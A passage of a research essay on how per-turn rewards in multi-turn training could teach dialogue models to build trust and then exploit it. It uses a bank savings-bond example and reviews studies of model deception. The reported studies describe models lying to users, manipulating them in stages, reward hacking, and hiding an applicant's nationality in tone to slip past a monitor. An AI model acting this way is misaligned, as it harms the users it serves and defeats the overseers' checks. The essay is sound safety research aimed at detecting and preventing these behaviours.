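None of these models received a per-turn reward. The measure also compares only the beginning and end of a conversation, so it can't distinguish a misleading opening from a misleading final pitch. An opening that makes the buyer more trusting without changing her beliefs about the house adds nothing to the score, even if the final pitch works only because of that trust.

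### Deception over longer interactions

Tests of existing models show more about how deception develops over time. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from market research to a launch plan. A second model acted as supervisor and updated its trust in the consultant after each attempt, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unexpected events added pressure, for example by destroying the survey data the consultant was supposed to analyse. A third model then read the complete history to look for deception, because some deceptive strategies become visible only when one compares statements made at different times.

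Deception varied between models and increased with pressure. Some models that seemed honest in short tests deceived substantially in this one. Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which one misrepresentation leads to others that escalate over time. These chains resemble a deceptive set-up in that early turns shape later ones, but they more often look like a cover-up than a plan to gain trust and exploit it. The supervisor's trust fell as the deception continued, so rewarding changes in that trust would have penalized much of the deception. Because deception generally lowered trust, this test provides little evidence about exploitation that keeps the user's trust.

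Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, looked more directly at the order in which models use manipulative tactics. They ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios on matters such as purchases, life plans and emotional support. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of it scored each conversation for 15 kinds of manipulation. On average, the models confused or reframed the issue mainly in early turns. Fabrication and false claims of authority were most common in the middle, and attempts to make the user dependent or pressure them emotionally came mainly towards the end.

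Yue and colleagues interpret this as a staged strategy in which the model first controls how the user sees the issue, then applies pressure. The averages don't establish that, because early framing and late pressure may come from different conversations, or users may ask for facts first and reassurance later. To show that the framing prepared for the pressure, one would have to remove the framing and see whether the same later turn became less effective.

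Changing the assistant's stated goal did affect its behaviour. When the researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer the user, prolong the conversation or increase dependence, its score for creating dependence rose by 0.70 on a ten-point scale. When told to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the model scored 1.41 lower. The same instructions made almost no difference to how well users of GPT-5.4 resisted manipulation. Goals given in a prompt are only a rough substitute for rewards in training, since a model can follow or ignore an instruction without having learned which replies work.

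*EvoEmo* (2025) optimised seller agents for payoff over several turns of negotiation and reports that manipulative tactics emerged. Its discussion explains how a seller could vaguely mention high demand at the start, then refer back to it later to justify refusing a lower price. This is the structure of a deceptive set-up, but the discussion describes it only as something the setting makes possible. It doesn't measure how often the agents did it or whether optimisation made it more common.

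Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents learn by rewriting their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, a client chose between them, and each agent then reflected on the session and revised its strategy once. Where the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's share of wins rose from 12% to 56% after the revision, and its bids contained more deception. But even before any revision, and without explicit permission to deceive, the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94% of single-turn sessions. The agents' underlying networks never changed, so the result shows how a model adapts its approach after seeing what wins, which is only loosely related to what a shaping reward would teach it.

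### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to change only the shaping reward and then measure whether trust-building is followed by exploitation. Wan and colleagues' tutoring models learned controlling behaviour from a per-turn reward, but did not take advantage of the student in later turns. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) is also closely related. It rewards a system at every turn for moving a simulated user towards a target state and penalises it for misjudging her state of mind. The rewards for movement are plain differences in potential, and the final potential is not cancelled, so the system keeps the reward for changing the user's mind regardless of how it did so.

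That method also trains the simulated user, rewarding her for resisting the system and for responding rationally given her current state of mind. Her resistance might make crude pressure less effective. The rationality check would not detect a good deception, because buying the bond is rational for a customer who believes she can withdraw her money free of charge.

A direct experiment could use the bank's assistant in conversations of three or four replies. The simulator knows the products' terms and the customer's needs, so the base reward should be computed from these, leaving no judge to be fooled about the outcome. The four numbers used earlier would then give testable predictions. Honest service would earn h = 1.0, building trust would reduce the reward by c = 0.4, and the total bonus for building trust would be b = 0.3. The researchers would vary g, the base reward for exploiting a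 user who trusts the assistant.

| Reward used in training | g = 0.9 | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | Honest | Honest | Exploits |
| Gain-only bonus for trust | Honest | Exploits | Exploits |
| Potential-based, zero end potential | Honest | Honest | Exploits |

Only the middle column tests whether the bonus creates the problem. The left column tests whether the bonus is harmless when the base reward is sound, and the right column tests whether the model can learn exploitation. Without the right column, honest behavior in the middle one might only mean that training was too weak, as it may have been in the ten-step runs of Williams and colleagues. Another version could reward plain differences in potential and keep the end potential, but the researchers would then also have to control how often the simulated customer notices the exploitation.

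Everything else has to stay the same, including the trust judge, the weight of the bonus, the starting model and the number of training steps. Correct shaping has no effect when GRPO works on conversation totals, so any difference there beyond random variation would reveal a programming error. To test whether shaping changes what the model learns during training, the researchers need an algorithm that credits each reply with the rewards that follow it. Training another version on single turns would show what happens when the later deduction doesn't reach the earlier reply.

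The model might exploit customers without any preparation, so counting exploitative endings isn't enough. To measure how much the opening contributes, the researchers could keep the final sales pitch fixed and replace the earlier replies with neutral ones that convey the same facts. If the pitch sold the bond to 60% of customers after the model's own opening and to 35% after the neutral one, the opening would account for 25 percentage points. They would also need to let the trained model continue many times from the same opening to see how often it exploits the customer, since a warm opening that nearly always leads to honest advice is not a set-up. They should then compare both results with those of the model trained on the base reward alone.

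Each training run counts as one observation, however many conversations are sampled from the trained model. Five runs for each of the nine combinations in the table would mean 45 runs, which is feasible with a small model, since Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter one. Designing the simulated customer is harder. If she trusts too easily, the assistant can exploit her without any preparation, and if she checks every claim, it can never exploit her. Before training, the researchers would have to confirm that the same misleading pitch succeeds more often with customers who already trust the assistant, ideally by comparing the simulator with real people in a version of the task where nobody can lose money.

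## How can turns be rewarded without paying for deceptive set-up?

The safest per-turn reward is the change in one fixed potential that is zero when the conversation ends. It protects the user if training uses the full return and the base reward already favours serving her honestly. If the base reward is faulty, the trainer can measure that reward after the model's advice has taken effect, or penalise the model for leaving the user with false beliefs. The trainer can also stop later rewards from reaching earlier replies, or add penalties as exploits appear, but not all of these remedies can be combined.

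### Turn the score into differences

A trainer who already scores rapport at every turn can keep the same judge and change only how the scores become rewards. The program stores each state's score when the conversation reaches it, deducts that score at the next turn, and counts the final state as zero. Every conversation from a given start then receives the same total reward from rapport scores. A misleading reply that raises the judge's score adds nothing to that total, so a rapport bonus can't make up for reward lost while building trust. Because the program deducts the stored score, the trainer can't accidentally add rapport at a high weight and deduct it at a low one. However, these deductions don't offset any credit the trainer also gives replies through retrospective attribution.

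All this works only if the later deduction counts against the earlier reply. Suppose γ is 1 and the savings customer's trust is 0.6 when she asks whether she could take her money out of the bond early. An answer that mentions the charge lowers her trust to 0.5, and a bare "Yes" raises it to 0.75.

| Reply | Shaping reward at this turn | Shaping reward afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with the charge | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
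| "Yes" alone | 0.15 | −0.75 | −0.60 |

The two replies score the same under the full return, but the misleading one scores 0.25 higher under single-turn optimisation, and nothing later corrects this. A trainer who uses this remedy therefore has to credit each reply with all the rewards up to the end of the conversation.

Shaping can only speed up learning and does not correct a faulty base reward. The theorem holds, but none of the dialogue experiments described earlier tested it with the end potential set to zero.

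### Rate the advice after its consequences

A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence her prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of valuing the advice. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a world model, which simulates what happens next given her decision and does not need the assistant's statements as input.

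The main test was a simulated marketplace. The assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and bought one product or none. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. In one version it chose right after the purchase, and in the other it first learned whether the product met the requirement.

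Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that didn't meet her requirement. If the product was suitable, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO on immediate feedback, averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for true utility. In one conversation it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When the assistant's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12, so the simulator doesn't need to be very good, at least when it only has to check whether a product has a feature.

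They then ran a study with 200 people, using versions of Llama-3-8B trained in the same two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, but the differences after that are large, so a survey at the end of the conversation would have missed the problem. However, the participants shopped to meet assigned requirements, in ten scenarios with answers generated in advance. The study is therefore good evidence about simple purchases but little evidence about trust that builds over many turns.

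The choice of outcome matters as much as the timing. The judge in SOTOPIA-RL also has hindsight, but it judges by the model's own goal, so it would reward an assistant for selling the unsuitable bond. Liang and colleagues judge by whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, so the same sale would lower the score.

Hindsight about the user's welfare lowers g, the base reward for exploiting a user who trusts the assistant. Once g is below h, the reward for honest service, no bonus for building trust can make exploitation the best policy. Weights that favour rapport early also matter less, because exploiting the user late no longer improves the outcome. A judge that overrates misleading replies can still make exploitation the best policy if the extra reward exceeds the gap between h and g. Retrospective attribution also remains risky, since a misleading reply can receive a large share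 of a mediocre score. A trainer can use both hindsight and correct shaping, because hindsight changes the base reward and correct shaping preserves it.

The simulation has to run long enough to include the loss. After one year, the savings customer's bond is worth £21,000 and the easy-access account would have held £20,800, so a simulation that stops there favours the bond. The loss appears only with the withdrawal a year later. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but the trainer still has to know that the charge matters in the second year. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the user and her circumstances.

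### Penalise false beliefs

Suppose the bank can't fix its base reward, which gives 1.2 for exploitation and 1.0 for honest service. A shaping reward that satisfies the guarantee would preserve that ranking. A penalty for false beliefs is meant to reverse it, so its total must differ between the two endings, which violates the guarantee. The penalty is therefore a change to the base reward, and the trainer has to justify its weight.

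In the earlier example with three statements about the bond, the customer's error was 0.3 after the candid replies and 1.1 after the exploitative ones. If we subtract k times her final error from the reward, the result is 1.0 − 0.3k for the candid replies and 1.2 − 1.1k for the exploitative ones. The candid replies get the higher reward once k exceeds 0.25, and a rapport bonus that is the same for both endings can't change that.

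The belief misalignment measure described earlier shows how such a penalty relates to shaping. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, also write it as an average of changes. If E_t is the listener's error after the speaker's t-th utterance and there are n utterances, then

misalignment = [(E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + … + (E_n − E_{n−1})] / n = (E_n − E₀) / n

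Without the division, penalising the sum is the same as rewarding differences in the potential −E, with γ = 1 and the end potential left in place. The total reward is then E₀ − E_n. If the trainer set the end potential to zero, every conversation would earn E₀, and the penalty would no longer affect the best policy. The penalty therefore works only through the leftover term, −E_n, although a leftover term of this kind is a fault in a rapport bonus.

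These differences also penalise a bare "Yes" about early withdrawal under single-turn optimisation, because that answer raises the customer's error in the same turn. They don't penalise sympathy that only makes her more trusting. If the model is trained on the full return, the differences are enough as long as the penalty for the later false belief outweighs what the model gains from it. Under single-turn optimisation, the model may still learn the sympathetic opening because that turn is itself rewarded.

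Dividing by n is a mistake in a training reward because the model can lower the score of a deceptive conversation by talking longer. If a conversation raises the listener's error from 1.0 to 1.6 in three replies, its misalignment is 0.2, but three more replies that change nothing would halve it to 0.1. Dividing by n also reduces the credit for longer conversations that inform the listener. The exploitative conversation about the bond lowered the customer's error by 0.4 in three replies, for a score of −0.13. A candid explanation of the bond that lowered her error by 1.2 over ten replies would score −0.12, which counts as slightly more deceptive. Using the total change instead of the average avoids both problems.

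Another measure that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, deceptive regret, adds up the absolute changes in the listener's beliefs. They note that it measures how much beliefs change, not whether they become more accurate. Suppose the customer gives a 50% chance that early withdrawal is free, and the assistant's pitch raises this to 90%, a change of 0.4. If the assistant then corrects itself and her estimate falls to 10%, that adds 0.8, for a total of 1.2. An honest answer at the start, which takes her from 50% to 10%, scores 0.4, the same as the lie. A penalty based on this sum would therefore discourage corrections and punish informing her as well as misleading her.

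Even the signed measure can penalise an honest speaker. In one of their examples, a seller truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it also has many bedrooms. Penalising the seller for this error gives the seller a reason to correct it, which may be desirable, but it also makes the score depend on how the buyer reasons. Training against misalignment reduced it sharply in the house-viewing task, but their listeners were language models with no instruction to suspect deception. The result doesn't show how the penalty would work with sceptical or confused people, whose beliefs are harder to estimate.

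### Keep later rewards away from earlier replies

A trainer who doubts the final reward can prevent it from shaping the opening at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's approval:

reward for step t = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the model goes on to do. Farquhar and colleagues call it a kind of reward shaping. Nothing is deducted later to offset the approval, so it changes which policy is best. They intend this change because they want the model to learn only long-term plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. They prove that a model trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards.

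Training one step at a time was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on proper tests. When trained one step at a time, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

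The loan experiment is closer to a deceptive set-up. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then used the rewritten text to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms than those of an identical Welsh applicant, and the next step used this difference to make the decision. The monitor did not flag this. Training each step separately prevented the model from learning to do it, and the model's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

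In the third setting, a simple agent had to push one box into a hole, and the task ended when it did so in view of a camera. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. Fully short-sighted agents with good approval did not learn this trick. When the approval was noisy, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons they still performed well without the trick.

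In the bank example, this method prevents the reward for selling the bond from reinforcing the sympathetic remark several turns earlier. The assistant therefore no longer learns to build trust in order to exploit it, but it can still learn the remark and the pitch separately. If the overseer likes rapport and gives the remark an approval of 0.3, the assistant learns to be sympathetic. If the later pitch earns 1.2 at its own turn and honest advice earns 1.0, it also learns the pitch. Together they form a deceptive set-up, even though training never rewarded them as a plan. The assistant can also learn a single misleading reply if that reply wins more approval than an honest one. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't solve sycophancy or other exploits that need only one step.

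The question put to the overseer therefore matters. Asking whether the customer trusts the assistant more would reward rapport for its own sake. The safest option Farquhar and colleagues describe is to ask whether the step would help the overseer finish the task herself. An overseer who wants to find the right account would approve of asking when the customer needs the money, and would have less reason to approve of flattery. This option is the most restrictive, because it rules out plans she couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to let her judge how useful the step would be if the model continued the task, still without seeing the continuation.

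Approval based on observed outcomes can still reward deceptive set-up. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as approval for the rewritten text. The model again encoded the nationality in the text's tone, this time to sway the frozen copy. Rewards based on sampled continuations, such as the lookahead value in DialogGRPO, also depend on outcomes, as does retrospective attribution, so a trainer has to give up both.

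Farquhar and colleagues cite this result against the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues. They prefer to use foresight and deal with sycophancy in other ways. But the loan outcome was faulty by design, since it rewarded the use of nationality. The experiment shows that a model can exploit a bad outcome measure through a simulation, but leaves open whether hindsight about a customer's real interests would have the same effect. The marketplace study, meanwhile, shows how easily an assistant can mislead a rater who judges by foresight. That rater was the customer, who couldn't see the products' features. An overseer who could read the bond's terms would be harder to fool.

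A model trained with this method can't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Shani and colleagues' objection to rating single turns also applies, since the overseer has to guess where a question will lead. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones. The method also can't be combined with potential-based shaping in the usual way, because a rapport potential would become a bonus for rapport.

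### Add penalties as new exploits appear

None of the methods so far helps with a flaw in a reward model that nobody has noticed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), described earlier for its multi-turn runs, looks for such flaws during training with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every new reply against the list, and the reward becomes

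reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Penalties that no sampled reply triggers any longer come off the list.

In the evolving-penalties study's counselling conversations, training on the reward model alone raised an outside quality score to 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6, but the score later fell to 3.37. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Without them, about 60% of replies eventually started with "Okay". Most of the 20 penalties concerned style. The one that came closest to penalising misleading framing applied to replies that told patients they had reached some insight before they had agreed to it.

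Without penalties, quality in the multi-turn runs also rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. The penalties kept quality high, but the reward model remained easy to exploit. The researchers retrained it with about 15,000 additional comparisons that targeted the known exploits, but this helped only briefly because the policy learned mostly different ones.

This is encouraging for habits that appear in many replies. A deceptive set-up is harder to catch, because the instructions require that a checker be able to decide every penalty from one reply and the conversation around it. The checker can't penalise a sympathetic opening for a sales pitch that hasn't happened yet. It could penalise the pitch for leaving out the charge, but only if it knew the bond's terms. With the full return, a large enough penalty on the pitch would be sufficient. But the multi-turn version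 applies each penalty only once per conversation, so a model that has left out one charge gets no further penalty for leaving out three others.

The sample may also miss rare exploits. The 32 replies come from 16 prompts, and a new penalty needs evidence from at least two of those prompts. Suppose the model exploits only the 2% of users who are gullible, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and each prompt comes from a different user. Only about 4% of checks would include at least two gullible users. A run of 200 steps has 40 checks, so the chance that at least one check includes two or more is about 80%. But that check might come late in the run, and the proposing model would still have to recognise the exploit.

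Penalties can also train a model to evade them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. The booking assistant, for example, learned to steer users away from booking once a filter had removed its lies. Dynalize has an advantage over a fixed filter because it keeps searching for new forms of an exploit, but it can find only what its proposing model can recognise in the text.

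### Compare conversations with the same opening

Before training, a developer can check any of these rewards with the test on totals. In the audit proposed here, she takes one opening, such as the bank's sympathetic replies to the savings customer, and writes an honest ending and an exploitative ending for it. She runs both conversations through the actual reward code, including the discount, the weights and the treatment of the final turn, then adds up the shaping rewards for each and compares the totals.

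We need to compare the pair with a third conversation, in which the assistant gives honest advice immediately, without building trust first. Suppose trust starts at 0.2 and the shared opening raises it to 0.4 and then 0.6. It falls to 0.5 after the honest ending and stays at 0.6 after the exploitative one. The third conversation has a single reply and leaves trust at 0.3. With γ = 1, the totals are as follows.

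| Per-turn reward | Shared opening, honest ending | Shared opening, exploitative ending | Honest advice at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level bonus | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gain-only bonus | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Differences, end potential left in place | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Differences, zero end potential | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The gain-only bonus passes if the developer compares only the two endings, but the third conversation shows that it gives 0.3 for building trust. That may be enough to make exploitation worthwhile if the base reward is slightly faulty. Potential differences with the end potential set to zero pass both comparisons. If the program stores each score and deducts the same number later, the totals should match exactly, and any gap indicates a programming error. Testing conversations of different lengths, including some that reach the turn limit, will expose mistakes that equal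 lengths hide.

When the totals differ, the developer can calculate the weight at which exploitation starts to score higher, as in the earlier trust example. Penalties for false beliefs should also fail the test, but by giving honesty the higher total, and the difference should be large enough to outweigh any lead that exploitation has in the base reward.

The developer should also check the credit that the training algorithm gives each reply, because single-turn optimisation can reward deceptive set-up even when the totals are equal. In that case she has to compare the credit for the first replies that differ, such as the bare "Yes" and the answer that mentions the charge. Training will also produce conversations that nobody thought to write, so she should repeat the audit with endings sampled from the model as it learns, and have someone who knows the products' terms identify the honest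 ones.
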